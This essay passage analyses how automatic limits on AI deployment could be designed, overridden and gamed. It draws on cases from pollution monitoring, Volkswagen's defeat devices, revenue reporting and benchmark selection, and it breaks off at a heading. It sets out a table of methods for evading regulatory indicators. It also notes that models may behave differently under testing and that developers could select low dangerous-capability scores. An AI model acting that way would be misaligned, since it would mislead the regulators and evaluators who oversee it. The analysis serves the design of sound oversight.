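A government that stands by its commitment may still lose the ability to carry it out. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Four are reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and other countries' refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of AI chips to places nobody tracks. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

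Training a model is easier to control than running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no one can reliably prove that every copy is gone.

Fixed thresholds also weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a law covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 10²⁵ at the slowest rate, or less than 3 × 10²² at the fastest, and the law would not cover either run.

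Barnett, who works at MIRI, is mainly concerned with stopping the development of dangerous models, but two of his points also apply to a deployment throttle. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, tightening the limit does more damage, so a limit that is bearable in 2027 may not be in 2030. And if much of the work moves to chips that regulators can't monitor, the trigger may fire without affecting total use.

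He also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. Taken alone, this argument would justify acting at any date, and it doesn't weigh the harm of acting too soon. It is more persuasive for the measures he recommends, which are fairly cheap: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring reports on capabilities, and talking to China. A throttle law could fund chip tracking and capability reports from the day it passed, years before any limit applied.

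### An override that is possible but expensive

Some overrides are justified, such as when a hospital network fails, a rival state is about to pull ahead, or the indicator turns out to be wrong. If the law provides no way to override the limit, officials will do it illegally or secretly, or lawmakers will repeal the whole rule. An escape clause is worth having if it allows overrides based on new information but not those based only on regret about the harm the limit causes.

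Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had an escape clause. A declaration of war suspended the automatic spending cuts, and two quarters of very low growth triggered a fast-track vote in Congress on suspending them. The clause did not help in 1987, when the economy was growing but the targets were too hard to meet and Congress was reluctant to make the cuts.

Requiring public reasons for an override is the least burdensome safeguard, and it helps when someone is ready to use those reasons in court or in an election. It is weak on its own, as Congress showed by openly overriding the Medicare formula for more than a decade. Making each override expire is not enough either, because Congress can keep passing new ones, as it did with the same 17 laws. Expiry works better if renewal gets harder each time. For example, an official might suspend a throttle for 30 days by publishing the evidence, but any extension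 would need a vote in Congress.

A supermajority requirement is stronger but hard to arrange in America, where an ordinary law cannot stop a later majority from repealing it. The Senate requires 60 votes to waive some budget rules, but it can change its procedures. Germany's constitution limits government borrowing. In an emergency, a majority of all members of parliament can suspend the limit, but they must also adopt a repayment plan. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The limit held until March 2025, when the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution agreed to exempt most additional defence spending.

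That much protection would be risky for AI, because the first thresholds will probably be wrong. If an ECI trigger of 12 points a year turned out to be a mistake, a supermajority requirement would make it hard to correct. Even established rules shift with politics. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened their process for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed reversing part of that in 2026. A notice period, which Kydland and Prescott suggested, would suit AI better. Lawmakers could change the threshold by an ordinary vote, but the change would take effect a year later, when the surge that made it tempting had probably passed. Emergency suspensions would remain available for urgent cases.

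A clause that lets a company loosen its own rules when its rivals cheat needs an outside judge. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether competitors' conduct justifies loosening, and they do so when loosening would be most profitable. A regulator with access to several companies could decide for all of them.

Barnett's ratings suggest that no override, even in an emergency, should allow a company to publish a dangerous model's weights, because no later decision can bring the copies back. A fast and fairly easy escape clause does little lasting harm when it applies to a cap on inference, since officials who wrongly lift the cap can restore it the next day.

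## How deployers can move the indicators

A deployer that expects a limit to cost it billions can press lawmakers to override it, or it can manipulate the indicator that would trigger the limit, which attracts less attention. Gaming means changing an indicator, or the activity it counts, to avoid or cause a trigger without changing the underlying risk. A deployer that stays below a threshold by actually serving fewer customers is complying with the rule.

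### How much one company can hide

When a few deployers account for most measured AI use, one of them can keep a limit from tightening by under-reporting, whereas one taxpayer among millions can't affect an income tax this way. Suppose three deployers each account for 30 per cent of measured use, and smaller companies for the remaining 10 per cent. If one of the three leaves a fifth of its use out of its report, the measured total falls by 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent. A true total 5 per cent above the threshold would then be measured at 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 of the threshold, and the limit wouldn't tighten.

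More generally, a company with a share s of the total that hides a fraction f of its own use lowers the total by sf. If the true total exceeds the threshold by a fraction m, the company escapes the trigger when

f > m / [(1 + m)s]

With m at 5 per cent, a deployer with a 30 per cent share has to hide 16 per cent of its use, while one with a 5 per cent share has to hide 95 per cent. With m at 50 per cent, none of the three large deployers could avoid the trigger by acting alone. If all three acted together, each would have to hide 37 per cent of its use.

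Small omissions therefore work only near the threshold, and they have to grow if real use keeps growing. Suppose a limit tightens when total use rises by more than 40 per cent a year, and the true rise is 50 per cent. To keep the reported rise at 40 per cent, a deployer whose share stays at 30 per cent has to hide 22 per cent of its use in the first year, 43 per cent in the second and 62 per cent in the third. If it reported all its use in the fourth year, the total would appear to rise by 84 per cent.

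The company that hides its use also takes the legal risk alone, while its rivals avoid the limit too. In an industry of hundreds of firms, that would discourage most of them from hiding their use. With three large deployers, one company's own gain may be enough to make the risk worth taking, as it would be for the company in the earlier example that stood to lose $2 billion in revenue from a ten-week throttle.

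### Nine methods and their traces

| Method | Indicator it moves | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel customer use as research, testing or free trials | Inference volume, revenue | Exempt categories grow while chip hours stay the same |
| Split use across models or subsidiaries | Anything with a threshold per model or per company | The same weights, chips or owners behind several names |
| Shift use or a release around a measurement date | Inference volume, revenue, capability scores | A dip before the date and a jump after it |
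| Move work to unmetered places | Inference volume | Chip purchases, electricity use and customers' invoices that don't fit the reported volume |
| Publish only convenient test results | Capability scores | Missing tests; the tester's records of unpublished runs |
| Leave out incidents or describe them narrowly | Incident reports | Logs, video, accounts from customers and victims |
| Inflate past use to win a larger quota | Inference volume | Work with no paying customer, which stops once the quota is set |
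| Rush deployment before an expected trigger | Inference volume, revenue, later the labour market | Releases bunched ahead of data publications; shortened safety tests |
| Set off an industry-wide limit that hurts rivals more | Inference volume, capability scores | A burst of discounted use or an early release just before the trigger |

Relabelling is the easiest method because the deployer doesn't have to change how the system runs. If a cap exempts safety testing, a deployer can give a customer free access in return for feedback and record all of that customer's use as testing. Splitting takes more paperwork, and lawmakers have blocked one version of it. California's SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so two subsidiaries with $300 million each still count as one large developer. A rule that counted users per model would need similar protection against a deployer that sold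 the same weights under two names.

How much a deployer can lower a reading by delaying work depends on how the regulator measures volume. If a rule uses the volume on the last day of each month, putting off a fifth of that day's work overnight lowers the reading by 20 per cent. If the rule uses the monthly average, the same delay lowers it by only 0.7 per cent. Averaging smooths out honest noise, and it also means a deployer has to delay far more work to get the same reduction.

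Moving work outside a rule's scope lowers the indicator for longer than delaying the work does. A deployer could serve foreign customers from a data centre the rule doesn't cover, or license its model to a large client that runs it on its own machines. The regulator's total then falls even though the same work continues. A developer can avoid a training threshold in a similar way, by stopping a training run just below it and making up the difference with more compute at inference.

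Quotas based on past use give deployers a reason to inflate their use instead of hiding it. Suppose a triggered limit holds each deployer to 80 per cent of what it used in the previous year. A deployer that needs 100 units a month can run another 25 units of pointless jobs on idle chips, report 125 and receive a quota of 100. But if it has a 30 per cent share of the industry, it also raises the industry total by 7.5 per cent, which makes the trigger more likely to fire. If it instead hides a fifth of its use to avoid the trigger, and the trigger fires anyway, its quota is 64. Lawmakers can exploit this conflict by using the same reported figures for the trigger and the quota.

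Deployers can rush to expand before a limit takes effect without reporting any false figures. If a rule applies only after an indicator crosses its threshold two months in a row, every deployer knows after the first crossing that a limit may arrive in a month. A sensible deployer would use that month to sign up customers and release whatever was nearly ready. In one respect this is worse than misreporting, because it adds to the danger the rule is meant to contain.

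An industry-wide limit also hurts some companies more than others. A freeze on new customers does little harm to a deployer whose sales have levelled off but a lot to a rival that was about to double its sales. If the industry total is 2 per cent below the threshold, a deployer with a 30 per cent share can push the total over by raising use of its products by 7 per cent, perhaps by offering a month of free access. The use is real and the discount is probably legal, so a regulator would need internal messages to prove that the offer was meant to trigger the limit.

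No automatic limit on AI deployment exists yet, so the closest evidence of how deployers might game one comes from figures that companies gave to investors, regulators and the public for other purposes. Some of these figures show intent to mislead, while others show only that the measure was loosely defined.

### Two lawful revenue figures, $20 billion apart

In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (one period's sales scaled up to a full year) was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave the figure as $50 billion and attributed the difference to sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners. Both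 methods comply with American accounting rules.

The higher figure came from OpenAI itself, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Mills's sources said that investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI adjusted its own upwards. The figure was loosely defined, and these reports don't establish that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone. Investors still came away with the wrong impression of a number they treat as the clearest signal of demand, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* explains.

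If a regulator set a revenue threshold of $60 billion, OpenAI would be a sixth above it under one method of counting revenue and a sixth below it under the other, with the same customers doing the same work. If OpenAI had 30 per cent of industry revenue under the method that gives the higher figure, switching to the other would cut the industry total by 8.6 per cent. This switch is legal, and it lowers the total by more than a deployer of the same size could by hiding a fifth of its use.

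A law that named one method would remove most, but not all, of this freedom. Accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted by Mills, says the choice depends on how a company views its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. A deployer could rewrite its contracts so that the cloud company became the seller. If the cloud company kept $20 of every $100, the deployer's reported revenue from those sales would fall by a fifth. Anyone who compared the new contracts with the cloud company's accounts would see the change.

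Annualising also magnifies the effect of shifting sales between months. When a company multiplies one month's sales by 12, moving $1 billion of sales from September to October lowers September's annualised figure by $12 billion. Using actual revenue for the past year would avoid this, but the indicator would respond more slowly to a surge.

### A box that no employer ticked

In March 2025 New York's labour department added a question to the notices that companies file before large job cuts, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026, and none had blamed automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, relocation and the sale of the business. Giella (2026), in *These states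 require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated the finding in December.

If one filer in fifty had cut jobs because of automation and every filer answered honestly, the chance of 160 empty boxes would be about 4 per cent. Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers nationwide attributed 21 per cent of their announced job cuts to AI. That figure is not directly comparable with the New York notices, because it counts jobs, to which a few large employers contribute heavily, and most of the notices are older. The difference is still large enough to suggest that employers attribute job cuts to AI in public but not in their state filings. They have a reason to do so, since crediting AI may make an employer look efficient to investors, while the same answer on a government form invites questions.

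A more innocent explanation is that the form is unclear. The legislature never amended the underlying law to match the new question, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. National Law Review adds that they may also be unsure what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of them. Giella quotes the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb, who says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The empty boxes are good evidence that the definition is loose. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal documents in which an employer credits AI with layoffs that the employer reported without ticking the box.

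Deployers fill in these forms only for their own layoffs. A labour-market trigger would therefore give thousands of other companies some influence over the indicator. Many of them would be the deployers' customers, with their own reasons to want AI supply to continue.

Several states are trying to get better information from employers about how AI affects jobs. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary each quarter. The law leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, was awaiting the governor's signature in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition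 Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

Another New York bill shows how closing one gap can open another. It covers job losses that AI causes "in whole or in substantial part", so AI need not be the only cause, but each employer still has to judge what is substantial. For cuts in hours, the threshold is 25 per cent of total working time within any twelve months. An employer that cut hours by 20 per cent twice, 13 months apart, would stay under it.

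### Choosing which model to score

The most deliberate effort has gone into moving capability scores. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks AI models by showing users two anonymous answers to a question and asking which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a sample between January and March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under assumed names.

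"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10, Reka, a small company, had one, and university laboratories had none. The site also did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one customers could use.

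Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. On the site's scale, users prefer a model with a lead of d points in

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

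of contests. A 17-point lead means winning 52.4 per cent of the time, so a difference that users would hardly notice was worth several places. In a second trial, with two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Two pairs are too few to establish the usual gain, and the margins of error within each pair overlap. But the margins give a rough idea of how much luck can raise a score. They are about 20 points either way for the identical copies, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 points if they are 95 per cent margins. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest scorer gets some real improvement as well as luck.

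Developers can also train on the kind of question the site's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. It improved little on other tasks, but a regulator watching only the related test would have recorded a large rise in capability.

Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise. Cohere had also noticed that the site showed its models less often. But readers don't have to take the experiment with identical copies on trust, because both scores are on record.

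The site's loose rules allowed the private testing, so Meta's 27 versions show a strategy but don't prove deception. Stronger evidence about Llama 4 comes from Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. His account suggests intent, although he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him, since he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

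Unlike Meta, a developer facing a capability trigger would want low scores. The method works just as well for this, since the worst of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too low. One lucky or unlucky result has less effect on an index such as the ECI, which combines dozens of tests. A developer also can't easily advertise a record score to customers and report a mediocre one to a regulator. That constraint is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, since few customers choose a model for those. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, which would distort the scores even if the developer didn't select which ones to report.

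### What Cruise left out

The clearest case of intent involves the self-driving car company Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they described the crash to federal safety regulators the next morning. They tried to play a video, but technical problems cut out the part that showed the dragging. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon had to cover what happened after the impact, but it also left out the dragging. A further report, 10 days after the crash, did not correct the account. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation,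 according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. It agreed to pay $500,000 and to run a safety compliance programme. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, provided Cruise kept to the agreement.

The case is more complicated than the charge suggests, because Cruise gave the regulators the full video on the same day as the written report. The video contradicted the report, which described a less serious crash. A human investigator could notice the difference by watching the video, but an automatic trigger would rely on the written report. AI incidents may leave even less to check, since the deployer often holds the only logs.

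### A simulated market for AI tests

Real cases show little about how gaming would develop over years as developers, testers and regulators respond to one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this. Language models act as the strategy teams of six imaginary AI developers, as four kinds of investor and as a regulator, while the 51 groups of customers follow fixed rules. Each run covers 40 months. To check that the results don't depend on the language models, a second version replaces them with simple rules.

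Every developer has a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, coding and communication. A test score is a weighted sum of those abilities plus some noise, and developers never see the exact weights. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted sum, with different weights. Across the 13 tests, reasoning gets about 26 per cent of the weight and communication 17 per cent, whereas customers initially give them 18 and 27 per cent. A developer that pursues high scores will therefore neglect some of what customers want. Dave and colleagues measure the result as the gap between a published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble the test.

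Developers in the simulation learn from the errors in their own predictions which abilities each test rewards, and put their research money there without being told to cheat. But the simulation fixes the weight they give to tests at 80 per cent when they plan research. Their focus on tests is therefore largely an assumption, and the simulation is more informative about what happens once developers focus on tests.

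Its main experiment examines secrecy as a possible remedy for gaming by comparing tests whose questions and weights are public with tests that keep them secret. When language models made the decisions, secrecy shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 tests but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning in all ten runs. With the simple rules, secrecy shrank the gap on nine tests.

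The secret tests widened some gaps because they weighted abilities slightly differently from the public ones. In a simplified example, a developer scores 0.5 for knowledge, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for everything else. A public clinical test weights these at 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15, for a score of 0.54. If the secret version moves 0.15 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises to 0.57, although the developer is no better at medicine. When Dave and colleagues kept the questions secret but left the weights unchanged, the consistent pattern disappeared.

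If a rule has a numerical threshold, a regulator that replaced a public test with a secret one could set off or switch off the trigger without any change in the models. Before relying on the new test, the regulator would have to score the same models on both versions and adjust the threshold.

The simulated regulator faces realistic limits. It sees public scores, incident reports and press coverage, but not the developers' true abilities or their customers' satisfaction. It responds more strongly as the incident rate passes each of three thresholds, and it can order audits, but these are advisory and cannot stop a release. In one run that Dave and colleagues describe, the leading developer suffered a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month as customers left. The regulator did not commission an audit until five months later.

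A single run is weak evidence. The simulation also makes the regulator's job easier because everyone learns of every incident at once, so no developer can withhold information about one, as Cruise did. Dave and colleagues did not test whether compulsory disclosure or audits would reduce gaming. They suggest both as later experiments and describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions.

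### What holds large companies back

Investors in real markets punish misleading numbers too. AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, even though both revenue figures followed accepted accounting rules. By LeCun's account, Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4 and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI group. The staff whom Cruise identified as responsible for its false report no longer work there. California also suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars within weeks of the crash, a far heavier penalty than a $500,000 fine.

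Large omissions also require many people to cooperate. To hide a fifth of its use, a deployer would have to alter records that engineers, accountants and sales staff all rely on, and its cloud providers would still have their own records. Any of these people could report the omission. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious AI risks. At least 1,300 employees called for pacing tools in July, which suggests that some would be willing to report an omission.

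Securities law gives executives a personal reason to be careful about what they report. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its financial reports, and can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A deployer that told investors its AI use had doubled but told a regulator it was flat would create written evidence against itself. Anthropic is now subject to these rules because its shares trade publicly.

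These restraints are strong against outright falsification, and are probably the main reason to expect that a large deployer would not delete a fifth of its use from a report. But securities law exists to protect investors, who lose money when a company exaggerates its sales and may not mind if it understates its token count to a regulator. A company's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out, and the cases on record are only the ones that were discovered. All of these restraints are weakest where the definitions are loose. For example, an employee who sees customer accounts moved into a "testing" category may have nothing unlawful to report if the rule never defined testing.

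## What happened to triggered limits in other fields

Governments have long used published thresholds to control air pollution, car emissions, withdrawals from investment funds and trading in shares. These rules have gone wrong in two ways. Chinese cities and Volkswagen hid excess pollution with false or staged readings, which better measurement can expose. Investors in American money-market funds and Chinese shares rushed to sell before a known trigger could stop them. Better measurement does not prevent such a rush, because the figures were already accurate.

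### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

In the 2000s the Chinese government graded 113 large cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed at or below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010. If p is the share of blue-sky days in a year, a city received

20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

points for air quality, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 20. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point, up to the 85 per cent that earned full marks. A day at 101 earned nothing, and neither did a day at 300. The grade affected local officials' chances of promotion, and their own bureaus collected the readings. The formula gave a reward instead of imposing a limit, but it worked without a new decision, and it gave officials the same reason to stay just below a threshold that a deployer would have.

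Real pollution depends on the weather and on thousands of sources, so days just below the cut-off should be about as common as days just above it. Ghanem and Zhang tested this with ten years of daily readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. In 61 cities, 55 per cent of those tested, days just below the cut-off were significantly more common than days just above it. Chance would produce about six such cities. They found no similar pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day passed. Suspicious readings were also more likely on clear days with little wind, when a false figure would be harder to spot.

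A sharp break at one value in a city's pollution readings is strong evidence of manipulation but not proof. A city can lower its pollution for real by closing factories for a few days, though it could hardly control the air precisely enough to create such a break. The test also misses some cheating, such as subtracting the same amount from every reading, which would shift the whole distribution without creating a break.

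Officials could lower a daily PM10 average without inventing numbers. The average required only 12 hours of valid readings, so a city could discard bad hours and blame faulty equipment. Suppose the air contains 100 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) for 12 hours and 250 for the other 12. The true average is 175, which is above the cut-off of 150 for a blue day. If the city discards seven of the bad hours, the average falls to 144 and the day counts as blue.

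### What automated monitoring revealed

From 2012 the central government connected the cities' monitors to a national system that received the readings in real time. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so any sudden change in the figures had to come from how cities had handled the data. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 µg/m³, or 35 per cent of the average level afterwards, while satellite measurements of haze showed no jump.

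The distortion varied widely. Among 74 cities with good enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant rise, and in 12 the estimated rise exceeded 75 µg/m³. Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the official thresholds after automation.

The new system also raised the minimum for a daily average from 12 hours of readings to 20. In the example above, the city could now discard only four bad hours, so the day would average 160 and fail. Greenstone and colleagues checked separately and found that the higher minimum does not explain the jump by itself. The central government could also catch odd readings by automatically comparing neighbouring stations.

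Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of cheating in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer ones. This may be because the two studies detect different things. A break at the cut-off reveals small adjustments on borderline days, whereas the jump at automation captures everything a city had been leaving out. A regulator who looked only for breaks at the cut-off could therefore miss the worst offenders.

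Automation also shifted some of the cheating from falsifying records to tampering with sensors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the detectors. China's top court and prosecutors then made tampering with monitors a crime.

A deployer that reports its own inference volume would be in much the same position as these cities, since it would own the meter and face the consequences of the reading. Connecting the meter directly to a regulator would make totals harder to alter, but the deployer could still label customers' work as testing. The bunching test would also be hard to copy, because a deployer that reported monthly for three years would supply 36 readings, compared with about 3,650 per city from ten years of daily data.

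### Delhi's missing readings

Delhi's Graded Response Action Plan restricts construction, traffic and other sources of pollution in four stages as the city's air quality index rises. A commission invokes each stage and can use forecasts to do so early, so the plan does not act by itself. *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR* (Mufti, 2026) reports that the commission invoked stage 3 on 6 November, before the index had reached the "severe" level, which starts just above 400. The commission was slower to loosen the limits. It had invoked stage 2 when the index passed 300, but that stage was still in force at 226 on 26 November, according to Outlook India's *Delhi AQI Stays 'Poor' At 226 As GRAP Stage II Continues* (2026).

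The index had failed when pollution was extreme. On the night of 8 November, when people celebrated Diwali with fireworks, many stations appeared to stop reporting fine dust. Hindustan Times' *On Diwali night, Delhi's PM2.5 readings climbed towards 1,000, then went blank* (2026) found that the gas monitors at those stations had kept working. The national pollution board explained that its software discards any hourly dust reading above 1,000 µg/m³, the upper limit of the instruments in use when the index began in 2015. The New Indian Express' *Delhi's extreme pollution readings fall outside CPCB's 2015 data validation framework* (2026) adds that the instruments have improved since then but the rule has not changed. The New Indian Express' *Delhi releases missing Diwali-night data* (2026) reports that a local agency soon released 125 of the missing hourly readings, which were all above 1,000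 and reached 3,744.

Kumar (2026), in *When Delhi's Pollution Exceeds the Measurement Range*, counted 255 gaps among the 1,416 hourly readings behind the next official index. Filling every gap with 1,000 raises the average from 269 to 400 µg/m³. Kumar calls this a sensitivity estimate because some gaps may have had other causes. If the local agency's 125 readings are among the gaps, filling only those 125 with 1,000 gives an average of about 340. The effect on the index can change the official category. Hindustan Times (2026), in *CPCB's AQI method understates severity of Delhi's worst pollution days*, calculated that two days would have counted as severe if the board had followed its own definition.

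This happened without any cheating, because a routine data-cleaning rule removed the readings that mattered most to the trigger. A capability test that has become too easy for new models has the same weakness. A throttle should treat an off-the-scale reading as crossing the threshold, not as missing data.

An opposition party has also accused Delhi's government since October 2025 of having crews spray water around the monitors to lower the readings, and it repeated the charge this November. Newslaundry's *Oct 27, 2025* (2025) reports wet ground but no trucks at one station. A tanker driver nearby told reporters that crews had orders to stay away since a video of the spraying had spread online. In The Tribune's *Delhi's AQI row*, officials deny manipulation and describe the spraying as routine dust control. The Quint notes that the action plan includes sprinkling roads in its first two stages.

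The accusation remains unproven, and none of these reports measures how far the water lowered a reading. But even the official explanation reveals a design flaw. If a rule responds to dust by wetting roads, and some of those roads run past the monitors, the readings can improve more than the city's air does. An AI rule would have the same flaw if a triggered limit made deployers block answers to certain questions and the indicator was a test using those same questions. Such doubts also weaken public support for a trigger. The Star's *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (2025) cites a survey in which 87 per cent of residents in and around Delhi had little or no trust in the official data.

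### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year before it can sell a car in America. Volkswagen's "clean diesel" cars could not go on sale there if they emitted more than 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in a laboratory test.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, published by West Virginia University researchers in 2014, describes road tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. Two were Volkswagens, and both met the standard in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads, so it was possible to meet the standard.

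In September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over software in about 482,000 cars in the United States. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise an emissions test, and switched on the full emission controls only then. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

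Companies can also game a predictable test legally. Carmakers in Europe could test cars with favourable tyres, temperatures and settings. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, estimated that European cars' actual carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015.

The annual certificate, a lapse-by-default rule, led Volkswagen to disclose the software that the test had missed. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted to the software only after the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA then told carmakers it would add test drives designed to expose such software. In 2017, the European Union began to require road tests for new models, at first allowing 2.1 times the laboratory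 limit for nitrogen oxides.

Capability and safety tests for AI closely resemble this case, because the model under test may behave differently from the one customers use. AI is also harder to check than a car, because a deployer can change a model on its own servers overnight, making the test result outdated.

### Money-market funds and the 30 per cent line

A money-market fund takes cash from companies and households, lends it for short periods, and lets investors withdraw on any working day. "Prime" funds lend mainly to banks and companies. If many investors withdraw at once, a prime fund may have to sell loans at a loss, so each investor has a reason to withdraw before the others.

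The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to stop such runs with a trigger that took effect in 2016. It was based on a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning cash and anything the fund could turn into cash within a week. If these fell below 30 per cent of the fund's total assets, its board could choose to charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on withdrawals or block them for up to ten working days. Below 10 per cent, a 1 per cent fee applied automatically unless the board decided otherwise. Funds had to publish their percentage of weekly liquid assets every day.

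A fund could reach that threshold quickly. Suppose it has $100 million, of which $36 million is liquid, and pays withdrawals from the liquid part. After withdrawals of x million, the liquid share is (36 − x)/(100 − x), which falls to 30 per cent when x is about 8.6. An investor who saw 36 per cent on the fund's website knew that withdrawals of less than a tenth of the fund would let the board block any more.

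In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion from prime funds open to outside institutions, roughly 30 per cent of the funds' assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou, 2021) found that withdrawals sped up as a fund's liquid share approached 30 per cent, the level below which its board could charge a fee or block withdrawals. The possibility of a limit was enough to make investors leave, even though only one of these funds fell below that level and its board imposed neither.

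The 30 per cent line also discouraged managers from using the liquid assets that were meant to serve as a cushion. The SEC found that some sold longer-term loans instead, at a time when few people wanted to buy them, to keep their liquid share from falling towards 30 per cent. In the example, a manager who met $8.6 million of withdrawals this way would raise the liquid share to 39 per cent.

A fund that is running out of cash would frighten investors even without a trigger, so no study can cleanly separate that fear from fear of the trigger itself. But *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*, a 2014 paper by Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi, had already shown in a model that the prospect of restrictions on withdrawals could set off a run that would not otherwise happen.

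In July 2023 the SEC abolished the power to block withdrawals under this rule and removed the link between fees and the 30 per cent line. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50 per cent. A new automatic rule requires institutional prime funds to charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of their assets, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The fee reflects the cost that departing investors impose on those who stay. This seems a better design, because an investor who waits risks a modest charge rather than losing access to the money. But the change also led several large managers to close or convert their institutional prime funds before the fee took effect in October 2024, which took the money outside the rule.

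A freeze on new AI customers would give people a similar reason to hurry. Companies that might want a model next year would open accounts now, and existing customers would run jobs early. But while an investor can withdraw everything in one transaction, a company can do only some of its AI work early. It can write software ahead of time, for example, but cannot answer next month's customer calls today.

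### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

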